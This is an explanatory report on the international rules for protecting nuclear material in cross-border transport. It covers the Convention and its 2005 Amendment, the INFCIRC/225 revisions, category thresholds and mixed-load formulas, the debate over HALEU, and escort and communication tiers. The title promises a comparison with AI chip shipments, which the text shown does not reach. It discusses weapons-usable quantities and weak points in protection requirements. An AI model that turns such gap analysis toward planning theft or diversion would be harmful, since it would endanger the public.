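# Physical protection standards for nuclear material in international transport, and whether they could protect AI chip shipments

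## Physical protection and the two documents that govern it

Physical protection means measures against the theft and sabotage of nuclear material and facilities. At a fixed site these are fences, locks, alarms, guards and checks on staff. On the road or at sea they include escorts, radio contact and an armed force that can aid a convoy. Each State is responsible for physical protection on its own territory, but a plutonium shipment between countries depends on several governments in turn, and weak protection in one country endangers the others.

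Two documents set the international terms for physical protection. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (the Convention) is a treaty that governments adopted in 1979. INFCIRC/225 is a set of recommendations from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Both sort nuclear material into three categories and set protection levels by category. AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Shipping them raises a similar question about protection, because they also provide a capability that governments want to keep from certain parties, and a thief could drive away with them.

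### The materials

A material is fissile if slow neutrons can split its atoms. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, so a large enough mass can sustain a chain reaction, which is controlled in a reactor and almost instant in a bomb. The fissile materials that matter most here are uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, now mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is called low enriched uranium, and most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium. It fuels some research and naval reactors and can also serve as the core of a weapon.

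Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant can then separate it chemically from the used fuel. Uranium-233 forms in a similar way from thorium.

Irradiated fuel, which has spent time in a reactor, contains plutonium, but it also gives off so much radiation that a thief without heavy shielding would risk his life. The 1989 revision of INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, sets the threshold for this effect at a dose rate above 100 rads (1 gray) per hour at one metre from the unshielded fuel. At 100 rads per hour, four or five hours of exposure would kill roughly half of people who received no treatment.

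According to the same revision, a technically competent group that stole plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 could build a nuclear explosive, and stolen material could also be used as a radioactive contaminant. The Convention defines "nuclear material" somewhat more broadly, to include uranium-233, enriched uranium of any grade, natural uranium once it is no longer ore or ore residue, and all plutonium except that with more than 80% plutonium-238 (an isotope used as a heat source in spacecraft).

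### Four questions about one shipment

Physical protection concerns whether someone could steal or sabotage the material. It is easy to confuse with three neighbouring fields because all four apply to the same cargo.

Radiation safety measures protect people from accidental harm by the cargo, typically when a lorry overturns. They include shielding, strong packages and dose limits. INFCIRC/225 has long treated its own measures as adding to safety measures, not replacing them.

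Under safeguards, the IAEA uses accounting and inspections to check whether a State has itself diverted nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 States and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA has no comparable role in physical protection. The 1989 revision of INFCIRC/225 disclaims any IAEA responsibility for supervising or controlling a State's system, and the agency helps only when the State asks.

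Under export control, a government decides whether a particular buyer may have the item by granting or refusing a licence. The licence sometimes includes conditions on how the buyer must guard the goods.

Only physical protection deals with the risk of leaving a cask of plutonium overnight in an open lorry park. A cask left there could still have faultless shielding, a correct entry in the accounts that IAEA inspectors check, and a valid export licence.

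### INFCIRC/225 and its revisions

The recommendations are the older of the two documents. In 1972 a panel of experts convened by the IAEA's Director General wrote a booklet, "Recommendations for the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material". Another group of experts revised it, and in 1975 the IAEA published the result as INFCIRC/225, the 225th in its series of information circulars. An advisory group modified the text again in 1977.

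The second revision, of 1989, came from a committee with participants and observers from 21 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and Iraq. The IAEA gave three reasons for the update: the consensus established by the Convention, experience since 1977, and a wish to treat sabotage as seriously as theft. Some Member States had already asked for a review of the category table, and a third revision followed in 1993. The fourth revision, of 1999, added "and Nuclear Facilities" to the title. The IAEA's web page *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* has entries for it from May and June of that year.

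The fifth revision, of January 2011, is the current one and made the largest changes. It is also number 13 in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series. *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2012), a set of course slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, attributes the revision to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made governments take nuclear terrorism more seriously, and to the need to match the amended Convention. According to the slides, the fourth revision had two objectives and 17 defined terms, while the fifth has four objectives and 39 terms, along with new provisions on finding stolen material and limiting the effects of sabotage. The work took five years, and *IAEA Information Circular 225 Revision 5* (2012), from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency that runs the weapons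 laboratories, says the agency itself played the leading part.

Another revision is now under way. *Chair's report* (2025), the industry's World Nuclear Transport Institute's summary of a 2025 meeting of the IAEA's Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, places the successor to the fifth revision at Step 5 of the agency's publication procedure, the drafting stage. A consultancy meeting was then planned for August 2025 and a technical meeting for October. The IAEA is also revising three companion documents, including the one on radioactive material that has no use in weapons.

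Below the recommendations, the Nuclear Security Series has more detailed guides, which do not bind States. Implementing guides carry the letter G, and technical guidance carries the letter T. The lead guide to the fifth revision is No. 27-G, the IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), which is 120 pages long. No. 26-G covers the security of nuclear material in transport, and No. 46-T gives technical guidance on the same subject.

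### The Convention and its Amendment

Governments began to negotiate a binding treaty in 1977, finished the text on 26 October 1979 and opened it for signature on 3 March 1980. It entered into force on 8 February 1987. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, the treaty's scope is narrow because States held in the negotiations that protecting material at home was a domestic matter, and would accept binding standards only for material that crossed borders.

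Parts of the 1979 treaty applied to domestic nuclear material, though summaries often say that none of it did. In the Centre for International Law's copy of the original *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979), Article 2 exempted domestic use, storage and transport only from articles 3 and 4, which contain the protection levels and the duties around export, import and transit, and from one paragraph on consultation. A party therefore had to make the theft of plutonium a crime, and to prosecute or extradite the thief, even if the plutonium had never left a domestic store. But the treaty did not require any party to guard that store to a given standard.

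The Amendment of 8 July 2005 closed this gap. The amended text, the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005), requires each party to set up and maintain a physical protection regime for all peaceful nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction. It also adds sabotage and smuggling to the list of offences. A State may exempt material that it reasonably judges not to need this regime, given the material's quantity and attractiveness and the threat, but should still manage it prudently. NTI attributes the amendment process to the attacks of September 2001. However, the IAEA paper that set out the new objectives and principles is dated 14 September, three days after the attacks, which suggests that the process began at least partly before them.

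The Amendment could enter into force only after two thirds of the Convention's parties had ratified it, and the number required rose as more States joined the Convention. The 102nd ratification, the last needed, came on 8 April 2016, and the Amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* reported that 50 parties had not yet accepted it. According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025), the Convention had 165 parties and the Amendment 138 by July 2025, and Mongolia was the latest to join the Amendment, in April 2025.

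That leaves 27 parties bound only by the 1979 text, with no treaty duty to protect a reactor against sabotage. The split matters much less for international shipments, because articles 3 and 4 are the same in both versions and the amended article 2 still limits them to material in international nuclear transport. All 165 parties therefore have the same duties for cargo that crosses a border.

Article 2 of the amended Convention excludes nuclear material "used or retained for military purposes" and any facility that contains it, and the preamble leaves protection of that material to the State that possesses it. The Convention therefore does not cover naval reactor fuel, which can contain uranium as attractive to a thief as any in civil use. The IAEA describes the 1977 and 1993 revisions of INFCIRC/225 as covering material "whether peaceful or military", but the fifth revision is for civil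 material and facilities.

### What binds and what recommends

The IAEA describes the Convention and its Amendment as the only legally binding international undertakings on the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities used for peaceful purposes. The Convention's two annexes are part of the treaty and equally binding. Annex I lists the levels of protection for international transport, and Annex II contains the table of categories that determines which level applies.

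INFCIRC/225 is not legally binding. The 1989 revision describes its recommendations as guidance that is "not mandatory upon a State". According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), the fifth revision rests on a broad consensus among Member States. The document still has considerable influence in practice. *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010), written from Australia's safeguards office, states that it had long been regarded as the internationally accepted standard. Governments can also give it legal force through bilateral agreements or their own law. For example, the American export rule reproduced by FindLaw (2025) requires recipient countries to provide protection at least comparable to that recommended in the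 fifth revision.

The two documents also differ in their level of detail. Annex I takes up about a page, whereas the fifth revision runs to 57. A State that met only its treaty duties would have a short list of requirements for its convoys, with much room for interpretation, and would be free to ignore the detailed specification in the fifth revision. Article 3 requires a party to ensure protection only "as far as practicable", and the Convention makes no provision for inspections.

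The overlap lies in the objectives and principles that the IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed in September 2001. The negotiators of 2005 wrote them into the treaty as article 2A, and the authors of the fifth revision built the recommendations around them. There are four objectives:

- to protect nuclear material against theft in use, storage and transport;
- to locate missing or stolen material rapidly and, where appropriate, recover it;
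- to protect material and facilities against sabotage;
- to mitigate or minimise the radiological consequences of sabotage.

The twelve Fundamental Principles, in outline, are these:

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| A. Responsibility of the State | Physical protection within a State rests entirely with that State |
| B. International transport | A State's responsibility extends to material in international transport until another State properly takes it over |
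| C. Legislative and regulatory framework | The State has laws, licences, inspections and effective sanctions |
| D. Competent authority | A regulator has adequate powers, staff and money, and is independent of bodies that promote nuclear energy |
| E. Licence holders | Operators and shippers bear the prime responsibility for carrying out the measures |
| F. Security culture | Every organisation involved gives security due priority |
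| G. Threat | Protection rests on the State's current evaluation of the threat |
| H. Graded approach | Requirements reflect the threat, the material's nature and attractiveness, and the consequences of theft or sabotage |
| I. Defence in depth | An adversary must overcome several layers and kinds of protection |
| J. Quality assurance | Programmes give confidence that the measures meet the requirements |
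| K. Contingency plans | Licence holders and authorities prepare and exercise plans for theft and sabotage |
| L. Confidentiality | The State protects information whose disclosure could compromise protection |

A party to the Amendment must apply these principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and most of them use "should" rather than the "shall" of a strict obligation. Principles B and H matter most for transport. Under Principle B, the exporting State remains responsible for the material after it crosses the border. Principle H is the reason nuclear material is divided into categories.

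### Where international transport begins and ends

Articles 3 and 4 apply only during international nuclear transport, which article 1 has defined the same way since 1979. The term means "the carriage of a consignment of nuclear material by any means of transportation" that is "intended to go beyond the territory of the State where the shipment originates". The transport begins with "the departure from a facility of the shipper in that State" and ends with "the arrival at a facility of the receiver" in the State of ultimate destination.

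International nuclear transport begins when cargo bound for another country leaves the shipper's facility. If thieves stop a lorry ten kilometres from the plant, the cargo is already in international nuclear transport, even if it never reaches the border. The transport continues after unloading at a harbour in the destination State, and includes the road or rail journey to the receiver's facility and any storage in a warehouse along the way.

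A lorry that carries the same material between two plants in one country is in domestic transport, where parties to the Amendment have only the general duties of article 2A. Under article 4, however, a State must apply the Annex I levels, under its national law, to material that travels from one part of the State to another through international waters or airspace.

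## How material type and quantity determine the category

The Convention sets protection levels for three categories of nuclear material. Escorts must watch a Category I load constantly and stay in close contact with armed responders, while Category II and III loads mainly need prior arrangements between sender, carrier and receiver. The category depends on which fissile material the load contains, how much it contains, how enriched any uranium is, and how much radiation the material gives off after time in a reactor.

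The table is in Annex II of the amended *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*. The fifth revision of INFCIRC/225 has the same thresholds, and so do national rules such as *Appendix M to Part 110* in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) export regulations.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg and above | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
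| Uranium-233 | 2 kg and above | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg and above | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 10% or more but less than 20% | None | 10 kg and above | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched above natural but less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg and above |
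| Irradiated fuel | See below | Depleted or natural uranium, thorium, or fuel with less than 10% fissile content | See below |

All rows except the last are for "unirradiated" material, which the table's notes define as material that has never been in a reactor, or that has been in one but gives off no more than 1 gray per hour at one metre without shielding. Separated plutonium is made in a reactor but normally counts as unirradiated, because reprocessing has removed the intensely radioactive waste.

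"None" in the table means that no quantity is large enough to put the material in that category. A fresh fuel assembly for a large power reactor holds roughly half a tonne of uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, or 15 to 25 kg of uranium-235. One assembly is enough for Category III, and a shipment of a hundred is still in Category III.

### What the kilograms measure

It is somewhat unclear whether 5 kg in the uranium rows means 5 kg of uranium or 5 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's *Guidance and considerations for implementation of INFCIRC/225/Rev.3* (1997) says that many States count only the uranium-235. In its example, 15 kg of research reactor fuel enriched to 20% counts as 3 kg, and 10 kg of uranium enriched to 90% counts as 9 kg. The research reactor fuel is therefore in Category II, but it would be in Category I if the States counted all the uranium.

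The IAEA's implementing guide No. 26-G, *Security of Nuclear Material in Transport* (2015), defines every uranium term in its formulas as a mass of uranium-235 in grams, but its worked examples apply this definition loosely. One example combines 1 kg of plutonium with "4 kg of uranium enriched to greater than 20%" and counts all 4,000 g as uranium-235, which gives Category I. If the uranium were enriched to 50%, it would contain only 2 kg of uranium-235, and the same formula would give Category II. Regulators should follow the definitions rather than the examples.

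### Adding up a mixed load

Thieves who seize a lorry get everything on it. Paragraph 6.5 of the fifth revision accordingly recommends that States categorise a conveyance by the total nuclear material on board. Plutonium and uranium have different thresholds, so adding their weights would be meaningless. The 2015 guide offers a set of formulas that express each material as a fraction of its own threshold and add the fractions. The figures below are the divisors, in grams:

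| Test | Plutonium and uranium-233 | Uranium-235 at 20% or more | Uranium-235 at 10% to under 20% | Uranium-235 above natural, under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | 2,000 | 5,000 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Category II | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Not counted |
| Category III | 15 | 15 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The shipper starts with the Category I line. If the fractions add up to 1 or more, the load is in Category I. If not, the shipper repeats the test with the next line. A load whose fractions total less than 1 on all three lines is below Category III.

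In a hypothetical shipment, a lorry in State A carries 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium to a harbour. A ship registered in State F then takes the load to State B, stopping at a port in State T. States A, F and T are parties to the Convention, but State B is not. The two materials travel together on each conveyance, and neither is radioactive enough to count as irradiated.

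On its own, the plutonium would be in Category II, because 1 kg lies between 500 g and 2 kg. So would the uranium, because 3 kg lies between 1 kg and 5 kg. Together they give:

1,000/2,000 + 3,000/5,000 = 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1

The result exceeds 1, so the shipment is in Category I. The 3 kg of uranium-235 counts the same whether it comes as 15 kg of uranium enriched to 20% or as about 3.3 kg enriched to 90%.

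The guide also describes a method that uses mass fractions to calculate a single threshold for the mixture. The shipment is one quarter plutonium and three quarters uranium-235 by weight, so the reciprocal of its threshold is 0.25/2 + 0.75/5 = 0.275, and the threshold is about 3.64 kg. The load weighs 4 kg, so it is again in Category I. Dividing 4 by 3.64 gives 1.1, the same result as the first method, and the two methods always agree. The guide leaves the choice of method to each State.

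Category III quantities can add up to Category II in the same way. A load of 300 g of plutonium and 8 kg of uranium-235 at 15% enrichment contains two Category III quantities, but its Category II sum is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which puts the load in Category II. Adding more of this uranium could not raise the load to Category I, because the Category I formula does not include uranium at that enrichment.

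The formulas can give the wrong category when a load is exactly at a threshold. For 500 g of plutonium, the Category II sum is exactly 1, which would indicate Category II, but the table puts 500 g in Category III. The guide says to use the table in such cases.

It is harder to say what counts as one conveyance. The IAEA's technical guidance No. 46-T, *Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material in Transport* (2024), takes its definition from the transport safety regulations. A conveyance is a vehicle on land and an aircraft in the air, but on water it can be the whole vessel or a single hold, compartment or marked deck area. This definition suits radiation safety, where the distance between packages is important, but it is less suited to preventing theft, because anyone who took over a ship would have all its holds. The guidance also recognises that a State may need to assign one security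 level to material spread over several vehicles in a convoy, and the same reasoning favours counting a ship as a whole.

Annex II of the Convention has no rule for adding different materials together. A government that applied only the treaty's table, line by line, could argue from the text that the invented shipment is two Category II quantities. The Category I result depends on a recommendation, or on national law that goes further than the treaty, as American law does. The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* equates Category I with a "formula quantity", which American regulations set at 5,000 g, computed as the grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium plus 2.5 times the grams of plutonium and uranium-233. For the invented shipment this comes to 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500 g. The multiplier of 2.5 is the ratio of the 5 kg threshold to the 2 kg one, so the American formula and the IAEA guide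 give the same answer.

### Fuel that has been in a reactor

Radiation makes fuel harder to steal, so the table allows fuel that was in Category I or II before it went into the reactor to drop one category while it gives off more than 1 gray per hour at one metre unshielded. For example, research reactor fuel with 6 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment starts in Category I and may move to Category II after use while it remains above that dose rate. The category is based on the original fissile content, so the uranium that the reactor has consumed does not lower it further.

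Used fuel loses radioactivity every year, so a fuel element in a storage pond can fall below 1 gray per hour and return from its reduced category to its original one. The operator therefore has to know the dose rate. The third revision of INFCIRC/225 gave no method for finding it, but the IAEA's 1997 guidance did. The IAEA prefers operators to measure the fuel under water in the pond, one element at a time where possible, and convert the result to the dose rate in air at one metre. Operators who calculate the dose rate instead must account for the fuel's structure, composition, time in the reactor and cooling time.

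Ordinary power reactor fuel, by contrast, moves into a stricter category when it is irradiated. Fresh fuel is in Category III at most. Irradiated fuel with less than 10% fissile content has its own entry in Category II, perhaps because it now contains plutonium and a large radioactive inventory. Under a note to the table, States may assign it a different category after considering the circumstances.

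Read literally, the two rules produce an odd result for fuel enriched to between 10 and 20%. A large fresh load is in Category II, but once it is strongly irradiated, the reduction may move it to Category III, which is below the category for less enriched used fuel. States can avoid this by not applying the reduction, which the table makes optional.

There is also a more serious reason not to lower the category. The reduction assumes that radiation would disable thieves before they could finish. According to the IAEA's 2015 guide, following paragraph 4.6 of the fifth revision, there are plausible scenarios in which an adversary with basic knowledge and resources could complete the act first, and States should consider carefully whether to lower the category at all. At the threshold, a lethal dose takes hours to build up, and the victims would usually die weeks later. The rule was plausible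 for thieves who knew the danger and wanted to live, but it is much less reassuring against people who accept the dose.

### Below Category III

Ten grams of plutonium, a drum of natural uranium and a block of glass with traces of uranium in it fall outside the three categories. The notes to the table recommend that holders protect such material "in accordance with prudent management practice". In the 1997 guidance, this means normal industrial security and safety, with no special physical protection measures. In practice a company would treat the material much like a valuable or toxic chemical, locking the store and keeping records, and would also follow the radiation safety rules.

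Larger quantities can receive the same treatment if they are in a form that is no longer usable for any nuclear activity, is hard to disperse and is practicably irrecoverable. The usual example is vitrified waste, which is waste melted into glass. Holders need not count such material toward the total for a conveyance. Article 2A of the amended Convention uses the same phrase for the material that a State exempts from its regime.

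A shipment in a low category may still need strong protection, because the table covers only theft for use in a nuclear explosive. Plutonium is also dangerous when inhaled. For loads in Category III or below, the 2015 guide therefore also compares the activity of the material with its A2 value. This is the amount of a radioactive substance, usually in a form that could disperse, that safety rules allow in a package not built to survive severe accidents. The guide recommends an "enhanced" security level for loads of at least 3,000 times the A2 value. Its example is 499 g of plutonium, which is just below the upper limit of Category III and has an activity of about 15,000 times the A2 value. About 100 g of the same plutonium would therefore reach the enhanced level.

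The shipper of that 499 g must then have a transport security plan, which Category III alone would not require. The guide recommends at least the "basic" security level for plutonium even below 15 g. States apply whichever of the two sets of measures is stricter.

A note to the table in the 1989 revision of INFCIRC/225 told authorities to decide whether there was a credible threat that someone would disperse plutonium. If there was, they were to apply any of the three categories, regardless of quantity.

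### Where the thresholds came from

The main figures have hardly changed in almost fifty years. As of November 2024, an American export rule, *10 C.F.R. § 110 app M to Part 110*, still reproduced the table from the first revision of INFCIRC/225, which lists 2 kg for plutonium, 5 kg for highly enriched uranium and 10 kg for uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%. Mangan and Kessler, of Sandia National Laboratories and the US State Department, trace the first revision to concern in the 1970s about threats to civil nuclear activities from non-state groups. Governments then wrote the revision into national regulations, supply contracts and cooperation agreements, and it became the basis for the Convention's protection levels.

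The lower end of the table has changed more. The first and second revisions defined Category III as "500 g or less" of plutonium, with no 15 g floor. The 1989 text exempted anything below "a radiologically significant quantity" without giving a number. A fixed floor is easier to apply, but it leaves small plutonium loads outside the table, which is one reason for the separate check on radioactivity.

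The IAEA's 1989 revision lists the factors that the hazard depends on: the type of material, its isotopic composition, its physical and chemical form, its dilution, its radiation level and its quantity. The table uses all of these except form and dilution. The revision gives no derivation for the 2 kg or 5 kg threshold.

One benchmark for the figures is the significant quantity, which the IAEA uses in safeguards. It is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded.

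| Material | Category I begins at | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20% | Never | 75 kg |

The Category I thresholds are a quarter or a fifth of the significant quantities. The invented shipment amounts to about 0.25 of a significant quantity (1/8 + 3/25) but is still Category I. The different purposes of the two sets of figures could explain the gap. Safeguards inspectors want to detect a diversion by a State in time, and their figures allow for losses while the State converts the material. Guards have to stop a theft while it is happening, and a group that got away with 2 kg might try again. A low threshold leaves a margin for several thefts, and for the possibility that someone needs less material than the safeguards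 figures assume. The documents do not make clear whether the experts of the 1970s reasoned this way.

The comparison is less reassuring in the last row. Under safeguards, a certain amount of uranium enriched to less than 20% is considered significant for weapons, although such uranium is usually assumed to need further enrichment first. In the category table, no amount of it reaches Category I.

### Loads that fit the table badly

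Because the categories have fixed thresholds, nearly identical loads can require different levels of protection. A load of 1.99 kg of plutonium is in Category II. Adding 10 g, about half a cubic centimetre of metal, moves it into Category I, which requires constant escort, although the risk has barely changed. The 2015 guide lets States make such jumps less abrupt by subdividing the categories or explicitly assigning particular materials to a category. The Convention also allows a government to give a load just under a threshold the protection of the category above. That costs more, so a shipper who has budgeted for Category II will want to see the rule in writing beforehand.

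Repeated shipments raise a different problem because the table sets no time period. Five consignments of 1.8 kg of plutonium, sent a month apart, total 9 kg, which is more than a significant quantity, yet none of them is in Category I. This can be defended because a gang would have to succeed several times, and the States concerned would be on alert after the first theft. Principle G ties protection to the current threat, so the later shipments should not travel under the old arrangements.

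The defence is weaker where small losses could go unnoticed, and then depends on the receiver checking that every package has arrived intact. It also fails where consignments accumulate in one place along the route. The 1997 guidance suggests that operators of fixed sites add together the material in several buildings within a small area. A port warehouse holding three Category II loads at once seems to need the same treatment, since a single raid could take them all.

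The table is most likely to require too much protection for diluted material. Two kilograms of plutonium as pure metal are in Category I, and so are 2 kg of plutonium spread through 40 kg of mixed oxide fuel, a ceramic blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. The fuel is heavier and needs chemical processing before anyone could use the plutonium. The 2015 guide acknowledges that chemical form and dilution affect how attractive material is to an adversary, but only practicably irrecoverable material is exempt from the table, which has no intermediate steps for diluted material that can still be recovered.

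The US Department of Energy uses a finer system at its own sites, sorting material by quantity and by "attractiveness level", which runs from assembled weapons down to highly diluted or irradiated material. It can do so because one department writes the rules, owns the material and employs the people who judge it. On an international route, the exporting and importing States might disagree about how attractive a powder is. Governments have been willing to let shippers pay for overprotecting dilute material so that States assign the same category.

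### Uranium just below 20%

The sharpest recent dispute concerns the opposite mistake, too little protection of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). HALEU is enriched to between 10 and 20% and is the planned fuel for many new reactor designs. One hundred kilograms of uranium at 20% enrichment contain 20 kg of uranium-235, which is four times the Category I threshold and puts them in that category. About 101 kg at 19.75% contain the same amount of uranium-235 but are in Category II, as are ten tonnes at that enrichment.

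Governments recognise uranium enriched to 20% or more as directly usable in weapons, but Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the practical limit is lower. They concluded that governments should reduce the civil enrichment limit to 10 or 12%. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group where Lyman works, said in *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) that high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel poses a greater terrorism and proliferation threat than the US government and industry had publicly acknowledged.

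The idea that weapons are possible below 20% enrichment has a longer history. A paper from Australia's safeguards office, *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, puts the theoretical lower limit at about 10% and notes that the mass needed falls as enrichment rises. The practical limit is much higher than the theoretical one, and the dispute is largely about how much higher.

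The American Nuclear Society (2024), the nuclear industry's professional society, with more than 10,000 members, objected in an open letter to the journal's editor in September. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, called the argument unconvincing in several respects. They also argued that an enrichment limit should be based on a risk-benefit appraisal, because a lower limit would have a real effect on what reactors can do.

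The American government first responded to the article by planning more study. NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby replied in a letter to *Science* in January 2025, which the agency also published (NNSA, 2025). *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, reports that she was finalising plans for a National Academies report on the fuel's proliferation risks. She named reactor type, enrichment, quantity and form as the important factors. Of these, the category table includes only enrichment and quantity, and for uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% it does not distinguish between quantities above 10 kg.

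That last point seems to be the strongest part of the case against the table, and it does not depend on who is right about the 10 or 12% limit. Lyman (2025) notes in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* that most of the reactors in question would need hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of the fuel. The experts who drew up the table could reasonably assume that no lorry would carry very large amounts of such uranium, but with commercial HALEU fuel, one might.

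A Category I threshold for such uranium would also answer much of Cosgrove and Read's objection. Reactor designers could keep their fuel at 19.75%, and the added cost would be for securing large loads. The threshold would have to be well above 5 kg of uranium-235, since a weapon made from this material would need far more than that, and choosing it would require settling at least part of the technical dispute. Still, agreeing that some quantity deserves escorts is easier than agreeing on a limit for a whole industry.

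### Why governments have kept the table

The best argument for the table is that a shipper, a customs officer and a regulator in three different countries can each work out the category from the shipping papers, without access to secret weapons data and without having to trust one another's judgement. The 1997 guidance also notes that physical protection takes extensive resources, and that regulators need a coherent basis for the measures they demand from operators. If the table left chemical form open to opinion, operators could argue for a cheaper category.

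The table is also hard to change because so many instruments depend on it. It underlies the bilateral agreements that Everton and colleagues describe, and national regulations copy its thresholds line by line. Amending the Convention's own table under article 20 would require a majority of the parties to request a conference and two thirds of all parties to adopt the amendment there. The amendment would then need ratification, the step that delayed the 2005 Amendment.

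These are good reasons to accept too much protection for mixed oxide fuel, but weaker reasons to leave ten tonnes of HALEU in the same category as a few dozen kilograms. Any State can require stronger protection on its own territory, but the material then crosses into States that may not, and the common table was meant to prevent such differences. Revising INFCIRC/225 would be quicker than amending the treaty. Governments could use a future revision to recommend a Category I quantity for uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%. The Convention's thresholds would remain the legal minimum, so a State that followed the stricter recommendation would still comply with the treaty.

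## Guards, escorts and communications in transit

The hypothetical shipment of 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 is in Category I if the regulator counts the two materials together. The category determines whether anyone escorts the load, how they call for help, and whether the ship may carry other cargo. These requirements also depend on which document a State follows, because the Convention and INFCIRC/225 use the same category thresholds but attach very different measures to them.

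### The binding minimum

The Convention's binding protection levels are in Annex I, which has one set for material being moved and another for material stored along the way, such as overnight in a port warehouse (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 1980).

| Category | On the move | In storage along the way |
|---|---|---|
| III | Prior arrangements among sender, receiver and carrier; an agreed time, place and procedure for handing over responsibility | An area with controlled access |
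| II | Same as Category III | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few, controlled entry points, or equivalent protection |
| I | Same as Category III, plus constant surveillance by escorts and close communication with response forces | Same as Category II, plus access only for people of established trustworthiness, and guards in close communication with response forces |

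During transport, the same rule applies to Categories II and III. The sender, receiver and carrier must make arrangements beforehand, and the people or companies responsible in the exporting and importing States must agree when, where and how responsibility for the transport will pass between them. In practice, these arrangements are contracts and timetables. The annex does not require anyone to accompany or watch a Category II load.

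The storage rules do distinguish between Categories II and III. The annex requires a barrier and constant surveillance for a box with 1.9 kg of plutonium in a warehouse, but neither once the box leaves by lorry. The annex gives no reason for this. Governments may have been unwilling to pay for escorts on loads of that size, or may have thought a moving load harder to find. The difference is hard to defend on security grounds, because thieves who take over a lorry can also use it to carry the material away.

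For Category I material, the Convention requires constant surveillance by escorts and conditions "which assure close communication with appropriate response forces". It does not specify how many escorts are needed or whether they must be armed, and it does not define close communication or an appropriate response force. Two unarmed escorts with a mobile phone might satisfy the wording on a road near a police station. A government can interpret Annex I as requiring more, because the annex introduces its lists with the word "include" and refers to "special precautions", but a government that wants its neighbour to do more cannot cite a specific provision.

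The binding minimum could be even lower for the hypothetical shipment. If a government treated the load as two Category II quantities, as the Convention's table allows, the treaty would require the prior arrangements and the agreed handover, but no escorts.

### The three tiers of INFCIRC/225

The IAEA's recommendations for transport are in section 6 of the fifth revision. They form three cumulative tiers, so a Category I load should have all the measures for Categories II and III, and more. The 2015 guide on transport, No. 26-G, follows the same order and explains how to carry out the measures.

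| Measure | All three categories | Added for Categories II and I | Added for Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Prior agreement on the handover | Transport security plan, which the competent authority approves | Detailed examination of the plan; separate authorisation before departure |
| Locks and barriers | Closed, locked vehicle, compartment or container; seals where practicable | Enough delay for guards or response forces to act | Vehicle, wagon or ship built to resist attack |
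| Searches | Search of the conveyance for tampering | Search immediately before loading and dispatch, then a secure area or guards until loading | Inspection of all equipment, stores and personal effects that go on board |
| Surveillance | No unattended load for longer than necessary | Continuous surveillance of the cargo or conveyance | Continuous surveillance by the accompanying guards |
| Guards | Enough guards or response forces for the category | Armed guards for Category II where the threat justifies them | Guards with every shipment, preferably armed |
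| Communication | A way to summon help from the conveyance | Continual two-way voice contact | Transport control centre; redundant, diverse and secure channels |

Category III loads normally travel with ordinary commercial carriers, often alongside other customers' goods, so the basic measures resemble good commercial practice. The carrier locks the cargo compartment, and staff check locks and seals before dispatch and at every change of vehicle. Packages heavier than 2,000 kg may travel on an open vehicle if they are locked or sealed, presumably because few thieves could lift them off. Guards are optional, but if none travel, the driver or another crew member should watch the load and be able to raise the alarm.

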